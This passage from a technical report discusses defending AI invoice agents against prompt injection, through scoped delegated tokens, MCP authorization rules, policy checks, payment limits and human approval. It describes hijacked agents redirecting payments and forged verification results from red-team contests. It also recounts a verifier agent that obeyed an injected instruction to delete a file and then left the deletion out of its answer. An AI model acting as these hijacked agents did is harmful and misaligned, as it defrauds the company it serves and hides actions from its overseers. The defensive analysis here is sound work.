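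The host should choose the permissions from the clerk's request before the model reads any invoices. If the model could choose them later, hidden instructions in an invoice could cause it to request more. Turning a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions is difficult, and Kasselman and colleagues do not cover it in their draft. The manufacturer could avoid most of the difficulty by writing a fixed list for each common task, such as entering invoices.

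Finally, the host attaches the token to the agent's calls to the accounting system. The system checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the token is meant for that system and permits the requested action.

### The token and the new log entry

The content of the invoice agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "clerk-0312",
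  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/ap/invoice-agent/copy-7"
  },
  "aud": "https://accounting.manufacturer.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:create payments:draft",
  "exp": 1791278400
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the authorization server, which signs the token so that any change to a field can be detected. The subject ("sub") is the clerk, and the actor ("act") is the seventh running copy of the invoice agent. The audience ("aud") is the only service that should accept the token. The scope lists the three permissions the agent needs, out of the ten that AP-INTEGRATION had. The expiry time ("exp"), given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 09:20 UTC on 6 October 2026, ten minutes after the server issued the token.

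When the hijacked agent tries to change the bank details, the accounting system could log this:

```
2026-10-06 09:14:22  UPDATE supplier 20417 bank_account  DENIED: scope
sub    clerk-0312
act    spiffe://manufacturer.example/ap/invoice-agent/copy-7
aud    https://accounting.manufacturer.example
scope  invoices:read invoices:create payments:draft
exp    2026-10-06 09:20:00
```

This entry narrows the eight candidates left by the old one to a single copy of one agent. It also shows whose authority the agent was using and gives a good indication of its task. An invoice agent has no reason to edit a supplier record, so the refusal could trigger an alert that morning, 34 days before the supplier called.

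An investigator can conclude from the clerk's identifier in the entry that the agent was using the clerk's authority, but not that the clerk wanted the change. A delegated token records only how authority passed to the agent, so the company still needs the agent's trace to find out how the content reached it.

### What each restriction stops

A company can limit the damage from a delegated token in several ways, but they address different problems.

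| Restriction | Someone steals the token | The token allows too much | A hijacked agent uses its own valid token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Limits how long the thief can use it | No effect on what it allows | Little effect, since the host can get another |
| Audience restriction | Stops use at other services | Limits it to one service | No effect at the intended service |
| Binding to the holder | Stops the thief, unless they also get the key | No effect | No effect |
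| Narrowing at each hand-over | Limits what the thief can do | Yes | Stops only actions outside the narrower scope |
| Revocation | Yes, once someone notices | No effect until someone uses it | Yes, once someone notices |

**Short lifetimes** help mainly when a token leaks into a log or a file, because it may have expired by the time a thief finds it. Kasselman and colleagues regard short-lived credentials as an alternative to cancelling credentials explicitly. Short lifetimes help less against an injection. The agent in the example tries to change the bank details seconds after reading the invoice, and if its token had expired, the host would have requested a new one.

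Audience restriction prevents a token for the accounting system from working at the bank. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) require every server to reject tokens issued for other services. The host should also request a separate token for each service, because under Token Exchange, a request for three permissions at two services is a request for all three at both, even if the agent needs only one at the second.

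**Binding to the holder** turns a bearer token into one that works only with a particular private key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the host signs a short proof for each request, and the service checks that the proof matches the key named in the token. With mutual TLS, the host and the service both present certificates when they open an encrypted connection, and the service accepts the token only if the host's certificate is the one bound to it. Many companies route requests through gateways that end one encrypted connection and open another. The accounting system then cannot see the host's certificate directly, so DPoP may be easier to use because its proof travels with the request.

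Either method stops someone who has copied only the token. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found in *Delegation Without Trust* that a stolen token worked in their system when the thief could also present the victim's workload identity. A hijacked agent doesn't need to steal anything, because the host automatically attaches the credential and signs the agent's requests.

**Narrowing** matters when one agent gives part of its work to another. Let C be the clerk's permissions, R the agent's registered maximum and T the permissions needed for the task. The invoice agent should receive the overlap of all three:

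S₁ = C ∩ R ∩ T

If the invoice agent asks a second agent to extract text from attachments, the second agent should receive the permissions S₂ = S₁ ∩ T₂, where T₂ contains only permission to read invoices. Each hand-over can then remove permissions but never add any. Hidden text that hijacks the second agent cannot make it draft a payment, although the text may still reach the invoice agent through the second agent's output.

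Token Exchange allows this narrowing but does not force it. Another kind of token, called a macaroon, makes it a property of the token itself. The issuer computes a first signature with a secret key k, and each added restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

σ₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The holder receives only the latest signature, so they can add a restriction but cannot recover an earlier signature to remove one.

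**Revocation** is much easier with separate identities. The manufacturer can stop the invoice agent without locking out four administrators and the nightly bank job. It still has to check what happens to tokens already issued. Jones and colleagues explain that cancelling the clerk's original token does not cancel a token obtained in exchange for it unless the company has built its system to do so. If tokens expire after ten minutes, the exchanged token remains usable for at most ten minutes after the original is cancelled. Revocation also depends on someone noticing the attack, and it does not undo changes already made.

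None of these restrictions depends on why the agent is making a request. In many deployments, a service cannot decide from an access token alone whether an operation is acceptable, according to a June draft posted with the IETF (2026), the body behind many internet standards. The invoice agent's token allows draft payments, but it does not show whether the account number came from the supplier file or a stranger. The system therefore has to check the payee and the amount as well.

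### Testing narrowed tokens

Dantuluri and Sundi report the most striking numbers for narrowing. They assume that the attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether a hijacked agent can exceed its delegated authority.

They first examined three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They ran LangGraph with a scripted stand-in for the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization rules. The three frameworks had no built-in confinement, so by default they would carry out a hijacked agent's calls even when the calls had nothing to do with its task. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add one. MCP offered partial protection, mainly because it ties each token to a particular server, but it did not require tokens to carry narrower permissions when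 one agent hands work to another.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. At each hand-over, it issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent. They compared it with a system that passes one broad bearer token to every agent. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with the bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the narrowed tokens.

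The size of that gap comes mostly from the set-up. The bearer token let the sub-agent reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment, while the 1.5 is the average number of actions in the sub-agent's task. A bigger environment would have widened the gap without making the broker any better. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and emphasize instead that narrowed tokens make reach depend on the task rather than on the whole environment. That principle seems right, and it applies to the manufacturer too, though narrowing would only take its invoice agent from ten permissions to three.

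The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so the added delay is not a good reason to avoid checking every call. But the test environment was synthetic, no live model took part, and the broker handled simplified actions rather than calls to a real accounting system. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and have not released the broker's code.

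The claim that the broker blocked a confused deputy attack needs some qualification. The broker checks a token's signature, holder, limits and revocation status. An agent using its own valid token can fail only the check on limits, so the attacker in that test must have wanted an action outside the agent's task. The broker would have let through a draft payment to the wrong account.

### The current Model Context Protocol rules

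Many companies will first encounter delegated tokens through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because so many agents use it to reach their tools. MCP's current rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026) and dated 28 July 2026, build on OAuth and make several protections mandatory for anyone who follows them. The host must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server.

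Authorization is optional, however. A connector that runs on the same machine as the agent should take its credentials from its environment instead, which could include the old AP-INTEGRATION key. The rules also use bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires.

When an MCP server stands between the agent and the accounting system, MCP's rules forbid the server from passing on the agent's token and require it to use a separate one for the accounting system. This prevents one service from misusing a token meant for another, but the second token doesn't have to identify the clerk or the agent. A company could follow the rules and still have every request reach the accounting system from AP-INTEGRATION.

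The rules also describe what happens when a token lacks a necessary permission. The server refuses the request and lists the permissions it needs. A host acting for a user should then try to get a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new ones. After a series of such requests, the token's scope is the union of everything the agent has needed so far:

S = S₀ ∪ N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ …

The same process made AP-INTEGRATION too powerful, though here it applies to one agent and one user. It also means a refusal may not be final. When the hijacked agent tries to edit the supplier record and is refused, the host may request permission to edit supplier records. The authorization server should deny that request, because neither the clerk nor the agent's registration has that permission. If the server instead asks the clerk to approve the request, the outcome depends on whether the clerk reads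 it before clicking.

Practice seems to lag well behind the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers reachable over the internet, which found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 of the servers using OAuth that the researchers tested had at least one flaw in how they authenticated users.

### Standards still in draft

Inside a company, one request may pass through several programs before it takes effect. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that accompanies the request through all of them. The token carries the identity of the user or program behind the request, a unique transaction number and details that later programs cannot change. In the paper's example, the details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. For the manufacturer, they could be a supplier number and an amount of €48,200.

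This protects the request against a compromised program further along the chain. It also gives investigators a shared number for matching the programs' logs. But if a hijacked agent supplies the details, the signature protects the attacker's account number. A thief can also reuse a transaction token until it expires, which should take minutes at most, unless the receiving programs check for transaction numbers they have already received.

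Draft 11 of Transaction Tokens appeared on 30 July 2026. The working group had reached consensus by late August and planned to submit the draft in December to the IESG, which approves IETF standards. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started its work. It is an individual proposal and has much less standing than the main draft.

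The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) is for services run by other companies. Suppose the manufacturer rents its accounting software. The clerk signs in through the manufacturer's identity provider, its central login service. The provider gives the agent's host a signed statement of who the clerk is, and the host exchanges the statement for an access token from the accounting vendor. The grant relies on the vendor already trusting the manufacturer's provider for logins (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026). Draft 04, from May 2026, was a working-group document rather than a finished standard.

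The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has adopted the method in an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which it has declared stable. Administrators decide centrally which servers employees' agents may use, and each decision is recorded in one place. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic has added it to Claude. Seven servers supported it at launch, including Asana, Figma and Supabase, but none was an accounting or payment system.

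Central control is clearly better than letting each employee connect whatever they like, but access under the extension still follows the employee's groups and roles. A clerk's agent may therefore receive everything the clerk's role allows unless the administrator sets a tighter limit. The method also doesn't affect how the agent uses the resulting token. In the version Anthropic documents, the authorization server checks the statement's issuer, signature, audience and expiry, then returns an ordinary bearer token.

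Products from different vendors also have to work together. The OpenID Foundation has invited companies to show at a 2026 industry summit that they can secure MCP agents across vendors and organizations.

### NIST's project and advice

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues begins a NIST project to show how these standards fit together. NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide detailed enough for others to copy them. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. The paper also raises the question of how to reduce the impact of a prompt injection that has already succeeded, and its scope includes tracking where an agent's data came from. Including both is sensible because a token alone cannot solve either problem.

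The paper suggests demonstrating the standards in office work, security and software development, not payments. According to the advance notice for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper received more than 600 formal responses and a demonstration project is planned.

NIST's August post argues that companies should not wait for new standards, because they can already issue short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a named audience. It also warns that moving to a modern system does not automatically reduce access. If the manufacturer's administrators define one broad role called "accounts payable" and put it in every agent's token, each agent will have its own identity but still have much of the access that AP-INTEGRATION provides. For finer control, NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe a particular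 action in more detail than a general permission can.

The post also mentions that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The manufacturer therefore has to cancel the AP-INTEGRATION key once its users have moved to their own identities. If the key still works and remains in a configuration file that the invoice agent can read, a hijacked agent can use the key instead of its narrow token.

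### Systems that accept only one login

An old accounting system may not support delegated tokens. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its main credential for a second one that the system accepts. But if the system has only one login for all outside software, every agent that does this gets the same broad permissions.

The manufacturer can instead put a gateway in front of the accounting system and let only the gateway use the login. The gateway checks the invoice agent's token, records the clerk and the agent, and forwards the request only if the token's scope allows it. In the example, the gateway would block the change of bank details even though the login permits it.

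This works only if nobody can bypass the gateway. The administrators would have to stop using the login by hand, and the nightly bank job would need its own token. The accounting system's log would still show AP-INTEGRATION for every action, so the gateway's log becomes the only record of who did what. The manufacturer would need to keep that log much longer than 30 days and put a transaction number in both logs if the old system has a field for one. The gateway also becomes an attractive target, because anyone who takes control of it gets all ten permissions.

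### Chains of agents

Token Exchange can record a chain of delegation by nesting one actor inside another. For example, a scheduling agent might call the invoice agent to process the morning's mail, and the invoice agent might call the reading agent to open an attachment. The token then lists the reading agent as the current actor, with the invoice agent inside that entry and the scheduling agent inside the invoice agent's entry.

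The record helps an investigator, but the standard does not allow services to use the earlier actors in access decisions, only the current actor and the token's main fields. If the manufacturer wants to block payments that begin with the agent that reads outside mail, its authorization server would have to apply that rule when it issues the token, because services cannot refuse a payment based on the mail agent being among the earlier actors.

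The history may also be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that Token Exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. They propose six ways to do this, some of which reveal only part of the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards also do not describe the acting agent consistently across different kinds of token. Two products that support delegated tokens could therefore still lose track of an agent when work passes between them.

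A standard for carrying identity and authorization from one organization's systems to another's is somewhat further along. The IESG had approved it and it was awaiting publication, according to a June 2026 status report posted with the IETF (2026).

### Customers who share their passwords

A company can require its own agents to use separate identities, but it has much less control over its customers' agents. Someone who wants an agent to pay their bills, or a small business owner who wants one to do the bookkeeping, may give it their bank login. The bank then sees a normal customer login and may be unable to tell that an agent is using it. The agent has all the customer's permissions, and because the bank never issued it a token, the bank can't restrict it with a narrow scope or identify it through an actor field.

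NIST describes this as a greater challenge than agents inside companies. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is in the early stages of developing ways to give agents their own means of logging in, tied to the user's identity. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase of their project.

Banks could encourage customers to stop sharing passwords by making it easier to set up a separate agent login than to share the main one. NIST similarly argues that the secure option also has to be the easy one. Until such logins are common, an agent may also ask for the customer's password. MCP lets a server request information from the user during a task. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information, but a customer who doesn't know that may type in the password.

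## Payment limits, separated duties and human approval

Even with a narrow token, a hijacked invoice agent could draft a payment to a stranger's account. Catching this requires examining the payment itself. The manufacturer can have software check each payment, divide the work so that no single identity can complete one, or ask a person to approve it.

### A policy check, step by step

A policy check is a rule that software outside the model applies to a tool call before carrying it out. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

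1. The model produces a call to draft a payment of €48,200 to supplier 20417, with an account number.
2. The host sends the call to the checking software instead of the accounting system. The software verifies the agent's token and finds that the invoice agent is acting for a particular clerk.
3. The software looks up supplier 20417 in the supplier file and compares the account number there with the one in the call.
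4. It compares the amount with the limit for a single payment.
5. It adds the amount to everything the agent has drafted in the past 24 hours and compares the sum with a second limit.
6. If every test passes, the software forwards the call and updates the total. Otherwise it refuses the call and records the reason.

The rule behind these steps can be short:

```
invoice agent may draft a payment if
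    account  =   account on file for this supplier
    amount   <=  50,000 EUR
    drafted in last 24 hours + amount  <=  150,000 EUR
invoice agent may read and enter invoices
refuse everything else
```

Because of the last line, the software also refuses actions that the author of the rule never thought of.

The third step works only if the software gets the account number from the supplier file, not from the model's output. Hidden text may mislead the model about a supplier's bank, but it has no effect on a comparison between two numbers. The agent must also be unable to edit the rule. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for this kind of check, runs it on a separate machine and keeps the rules and keys where the agent has no credentials to read or change them.

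In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision, which is small compared with the several seconds a model often takes to produce a call.

Writing the same rule into the model's instructions would be easier but much less dependable than using a program that compares two numbers, which gives the same answer every time. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to seek explicit approval before any dangerous operation on a computer, then gave them each case five times. Depending on the model, the five decisions agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

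Payment rules that are each sound can still combine into a bad policy. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, runs eight tests in a fixed order for each rule, and approves a payment if any one of the agent's rules allows it. This is deliberate, since it lets a company write a separate rule for each supplier. But it also means that an emergency rule with a high limit would override the everyday one until somebody removed it. AESP requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

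### Small payments and running totals

A limit on each payment does little against an attacker who can make many payments. If the limit is c and the agent makes n payments, the company can lose up to n × c. The manufacturer's limit has to be above €48,200 for the software to accept the supplier's real invoice. With a limit of €50,000, a hijacked agent could send out €980,000 in 20 payments of €49,000 without exceeding it. Lowering the limit to €5,000 would block the real invoice, and the attacker could still reach the same total with 200 payments of €4,900.

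The comparison with the supplier file would stop these payments if they went to a recipient who isn't listed there. Payment limits matter when that comparison fails, for instance because the attacker has a supplier account or has already changed the file.

A cumulative limit covers the sum. If S is what the agent has drafted in the past 24 hours, a is the new amount and L is the limit, the software allows the payment only if

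S + a ≤ L

With L at €150,000, the first three payments of €49,000 would pass and the fourth would fail. The company could still lose up to €150,000 a day until someone noticed, or €600,000 over four days, so a refusal under this rule should alert someone. Ideally, L is only a little above the total the agent pays on its busiest normal day.

A daily payment limit works only if the invoice agent and the administrators have separate identities. If the administrators release €2 million of payments a day through AP-INTEGRATION, the limit on that account has to be at least €2 million, and a hijacked invoice agent using the same account could spend whatever the administrators had not yet used. The limit also has to cover all running copies of the registered agent combined. Otherwise seven copies, each with a limit of €150,000, could pay out €1.05 million a day.

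Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. One difficulty is the delay between checking a request and making the payment. Suppose a team has spent nine of the ten credits in its daily budget, and two agents each request one more. If the software checks both requests before either payment goes through, it counts nine credits spent each time and approves both, so the team spends 11.

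Peng and Wu (2026) call this stale authorization in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. They tested it with 256 scripted transfers drawing on the same budget, which covered only 50. Software that checked the total first and paid afterwards let through about 80 transfers. When the check and the payment formed a single database transaction, exactly 50 went through. A company that runs several copies of its invoice agent could easily make the same mistake, and a test with one copy wouldn't reveal it.

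The company also has to decide which requests count towards the total. aiAuthZ limits how often an agent may use each tool and doesn't count refused calls, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with them. AESP reserves a payment's amount while the payment is awaiting its signature, and keeps it reserved after the signed payment has left the system, because the agent could still send it.

A limit on the number of changes is sometimes more useful than a limit on the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one alternative recipient for each payment but expects at most one correction. Suppose the 12-unit payment should go to its alternative recipient, but the software can't yet verify this when the payments are due.

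A limit on the total amount of corrections must be at least 12 units to allow that correction. A hijacked agent could then send the 12 units to the old recipient and all three smaller payments to the wrong alternatives, so all 24 units would go to the wrong recipients. Each payment would still have a valid signature and an approved recipient. If the software allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the worst loss is 16 units, made up of the 12-unit payment and one smaller payment. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can reduce this worst-case loss without information about which correction is right.

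The advantage was smaller with more realistic amounts. It was about 16–17% in one set of simulated bank payments and under 3% in another test, and it disappears if all the payments are for the same amount. But the principle is easy to apply to accounts payable, where a company could allow one or two payments a day to recently changed accounts and hold the rest.

### The APort Vault test

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) provides the best evidence on how such a check performs under attack. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for a share of $6,500 in prizes by trying to persuade a payment agent in a simulated bank to send money to recipients outside its policy. They produced 4,371 usable attacks in 1,128 sessions.

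Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each attack ran in two forms, one with only the attacker's last message and one with the whole conversation. In half of the planned runs, the bank carried out any transfer the model requested. In the other half, a program first checked each transfer against the policy, using the Open Agent Passport, a specification for deciding whether a tool call may run. Nearly 226,000 runs finished.

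The contest had five levels, each with its own policy, and Uchibeke replayed every attack at its original level.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Runs with a forbidden payment, model alone | Runs with a forbidden payment, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2 to 4 | One to three named recipients, with maximum payments of $500 to $2,500 | 140 of 76,842 | 0 of 69,297 |
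| 5 | No payments | 5,362 of 22,320 | 0 of 20,109 |

Levels 2 to 4 provide the useful comparison, because at Level 5 the model's instructions told it to request transfers and said that a guard would intercept them. The high Level 5 figure without the check therefore shows little about how easily attackers fool models. Some unchecked runs at Levels 2 to 4 had no matching run with the check. Among the 68,970 pairs with the same model, attack and form, there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

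If something never happens in n independent tries, its true rate is probably below 3/n (the usual 95% bound), but not necessarily zero. Attacks from one session resemble each other, so Uchibeke counted the 790 sessions behind the checked runs instead of the runs, which gives an upper bound of 3/790, or 0.38% per session. The data therefore can't rule out a success rate of about one session in 260.

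The check let payments through in 25,370 runs, so its score of zero did not come from refusing everything. It refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested at these levels, 148 because the recipient was forbidden and only 13 because the transfer exceeded a limit. The test is therefore good evidence for lists of permitted recipients but weak evidence for spending limits, although Levels 3 and 4 had both.

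In 103 attempts, the attacker's message included a fake result from the bank's recipient-verification tool, which made it look as though the bank had already approved the payee. When Uchibeke replayed these conversations in full without the check, they led to 111 forbidden payments across seven models. With the check, they led to none, because the program compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation. A message claiming that "the supplier's new account has been verified" uses the same kind of false assurance.

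The check seems worth having even with a good model, because it takes only 53 milliseconds per payment. Uchibeke argues that a company can't know how much risk remains after it picks the best model, whereas a correct policy limits that risk. This seems right, though the risk was already low in these tests. Without the check, five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments at Levels 2 to 4, and the overall rate was under 0.2%. The 140 cases came from just 24 sessions, one of which accounted for 67.

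The results are also limited because the bank was simulated and had only one transfer tool. The attackers wrote to the agent directly, so the test didn't cover instructions hidden in an invoice, though a check that ignores the model's reasons should work equally well against both. The test included no ordinary customers, so it doesn't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment. Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the test, and founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. However, the outcome was based on recorded transfers, not judgement, and Uchibeke has released most of the data, so others can verify the counts.

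The most important gap is payments to permitted recipients. At Level 4, the models requested a transfer in 79% of the unchecked runs, nearly always to the one recipient on the list. The policy allowed these payments if they met its other conditions, and Uchibeke did not assess whether any were wrongful. At a company with 2,000 approved suppliers, such a policy could allow many different wrong payments.

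### Preparing, approving and releasing

Long before they had agents, finance departments separated duties so that no single identity could both prepare and approve the same transaction. Once AP-INTEGRATION is gone, the manufacturer can divide the work among identities that each have only some of the permissions it requires.

| Step | Who does it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the payment | The invoice agent, for a clerk | Approve or release payments, or edit supplier records |
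| Approve the payment | The head of accounts payable | Draft or release payments |
| Release the money | An employee in the treasury department | Draft or approve payments |
| Change bank details | An employee who maintains supplier records | Draft, approve or release payments |

The accounting system has to check that the requester and approver of a payment are different people, as well as different accounts. If a clerk asks the agent to draft a payment and then approves the draft, the log shows two identities, but one person has both requested and approved the payment. A delegated token makes this easy to detect because it identifies the clerk, so the system can require an approver who is neither the agent nor the person it acts for.

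Before a change of bank details takes effect, an employee should also phone the supplier on the number already on file. Until then, the new account number stays pending, and payments either go to the old account or wait. The employee must not use a number from the invoice or the email, since the attacker may have written it. The agent must not be able to edit the supplier's telephone number. Otherwise the attacker could use the agent to change the phone number first, wait a week, change the bank details, and then answer the employee's call.

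An approval should also include the account number and lapse if anything in the payment changes. The manufacturer's payment run takes the account number from the supplier's record on Thursday. If a manager approves "supplier 20417, €48,200" on Monday and a hijacked agent changes that number on Tuesday, the approval still stands and the money goes to the attacker.

Tests of the first version of Jing's system, which controlled an agent's commands on a computer, exposed this flaw. The system checked the agent's stated action but not the file that it then ran. In two of seven tests, Jing replaced the contents of an approved file and the system ran the new version, which deleted a decoy file. The system also accepted some approvals more than once. Jing then tied each approval to the file's exact contents and made it valid for a single use. After these changes, none of the seven attacks ran and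 every reused approval failed.

Jing's system refuses a payment if nobody answers the approval request. This is the right default for payments, even though a supplier will occasionally have to wait because a manager is on holiday.

### Two agents reading the same invoice

The approver could also be an agent. A second agent is fast and doesn't get bored, and it can have its own identity with permission to approve but not to draft. The accounting system would then treat the two agents as separate parties, and Chen and colleagues would count them as two participants who must act together.

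But separate permissions don't make the two agents independent. If both read the attachment from the €48,200 example, both receive the hidden text. The attacker has to fool two models, but the hidden text in a single document can address both.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) includes a recorded run in which a verifying agent followed an injected instruction. A user asked a group of agents for advice on Python programming from a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file. One agent did the work, and another was assigned to verify it. The verifier fetched the page itself, confirmed that the summary had the right title, headings and topics, and also deleted the file. The final answer didn't mention the deletion. This was a single run with one family of models, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

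Even without an attacker, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independent judges would have been expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once. Using models from different companies helps only so much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that the more accurate models were more alike in this respect.

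The same correlation gives a rough idea of what it means for payments. If a document fools each of two agents with probability p, the chance that it fools both is

p² + φp(1 − p)

If p is 1% and the two models' errors are uncorrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.39, it is about 0.4%, roughly 40 times as high. The nine judges were labelling text and nobody was trying to mislead them, so the figure for a poisoned invoice could be quite different. It is probably higher when an attacker has tested the text on both models.

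The risk is even greater if the second agent reads only the first agent's report. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), a compromised validating agent let actions through without genuine review, but a permission check outside the models still blocked the unauthorized ones.

Checking the original record can reduce errors. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) studied agents that relied on reports from another agent that had been misled. In one simulation, errors fell from 15 of 40 cases to 3 when a verifier had the misled agent quote the original record. A verifier that was told only that the stored information might be unreliable did about as well, with 1 error in 40 cases.

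In accounts payable, the attacker may have written the invoice itself, so a second agent that checks a payment by rereading the invoice will also read the hidden text. The second agent should instead read records that outsiders can't write to, such as the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's confirmed bank details, and receive only the amount and account number from the proposed payment. Because this leaves little to interpret, an ordinary program may be able to do the comparison, with the second agent used only when the records disagree.

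### What a human approver needs to see

A person who approves payments can catch problems that no rule anticipates, but only with the right information. In one *GreyZone* run, a banking assistant took the wrong payee, Alice, from a note on an invoice and then asked the user to confirm the payment. A user who remembered the vendor's name might have noticed the error, but it would have been hard to spot from a request that showed only "Pay Alice?"

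*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that asked for approval before merging a malicious change. The explanation on the screen came from the model, which had been fooled, so the merge looked safe. The same would happen if the invoice agent wrote the summary for the person approving its payment. The accounting system should produce the summary from its own records, perhaps like this:

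```
Supplier 20417                         EUR 48,200.00
Pay to      account ending 7731
            CHANGED 6 Oct 09:14 by invoice agent
            previous account ending 2094, 31 payments
Call-back   none recorded
Order       matches        Delivery    matches
```

The third and fifth lines matter most, and a screen that showed only the supplier and the amount would omit them. Many current agents show even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in use are a raw command on a single line, and that prompts without context leave the user "essentially guessing".

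Approval protects a company only if the agent cannot reach the channel the approval comes through, as Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-HITL*.

### Approval fatigue and cost

Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles 500 invoices a day and a manager has to approve each one. Over 250 working days, that is 125,000 approvals. If only one invoice is malicious, approving without looking is the right decision 124,999 times, so the manager is unlikely to still be reading carefully when the malicious one arrives.

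NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on login systems in which a thief sends so many login requests to someone's phone that the owner eventually accepts one. NIST warns that reflexive approval undermines the accountability it is supposed to provide. The company then has a record of a person approving a payment they never really considered.

Most of the evidence on human approval comes from software development. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of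 time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, found that agent makers still rely on approval.

A finance approver may be more careful than a programmer in a hurry, because they can see the money involved and their name is on the record. But accounts payable departments already process invoices in bulk, and ordinary invoice fraud gets past them. There seems to be no good measurement of how often finance approvers catch an agent's bad payment.

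If a person spends two minutes reviewing each invoice, 500 invoices take almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees can work in a day. At €40 an hour, the direct cost of each review is about €1.33. That is trivial for a €48,200 payment, hard to justify for a €15 one, and much harder to justify for the tiny payments that some agents make to online services. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) puts the cost of a $1 review at 143 times the median payment of this kind.

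The manufacturer could have managers review fewer payments more carefully. Software could approve payments that match an order, a delivery and an account that hasn't changed for months, and send people only the exceptions, such as first payments to a new account or amounts over €25,000. If 5% of invoices are exceptions, a manager has 25 a day and can spend five minutes on each in about two hours. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no agent product that adjusted its approval prompts to the level of risk, though finance departments have used approval thresholds for years. Attackers can keep payments below a threshold, which is another reason to have a cumulative limit.

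Approving a whole plan or payment run at once also reduces the number of prompts. This works if the approval covers the exact list of payments. If it leaves the agent a choice of recipients, the agent can combine approved payments into a wrong batch, as in the example from Zheng and colleagues.

The facts may also change while a person is deciding whether to approve a payment. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, another transfer used up the budget while a payment was awaiting approval. Software that checked the budget again after the approval had to refuse the payment, while software that had reserved the money at the start could still make it. The manufacturer needs to check bank details again after approval in either case, because reserving the money does not help if the account number has changed since the manager looked at it.

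### The €48,200 invoice under each control

In the original attack, hidden text makes the invoice agent change the supplier's bank details on Tuesday morning, and Thursday's payment run sends €48,200 to the attacker. The table shows what happens if the manufacturer keeps AP-INTEGRATION and adds one control at a time.

| Control added | What happens | Where the attack stops |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of €50,000 per payment | The payment is €1,800 below the limit | It doesn't |
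| Limit of €150,000 a day | The payment passes unless the day's total is already above €101,800 | Normally it doesn't |
| Account must match the supplier file | The hidden text has already changed the file, so the numbers match | It doesn't |
| List of actions the agent may take | The software refuses to edit the supplier record | Tuesday, 09:14 |
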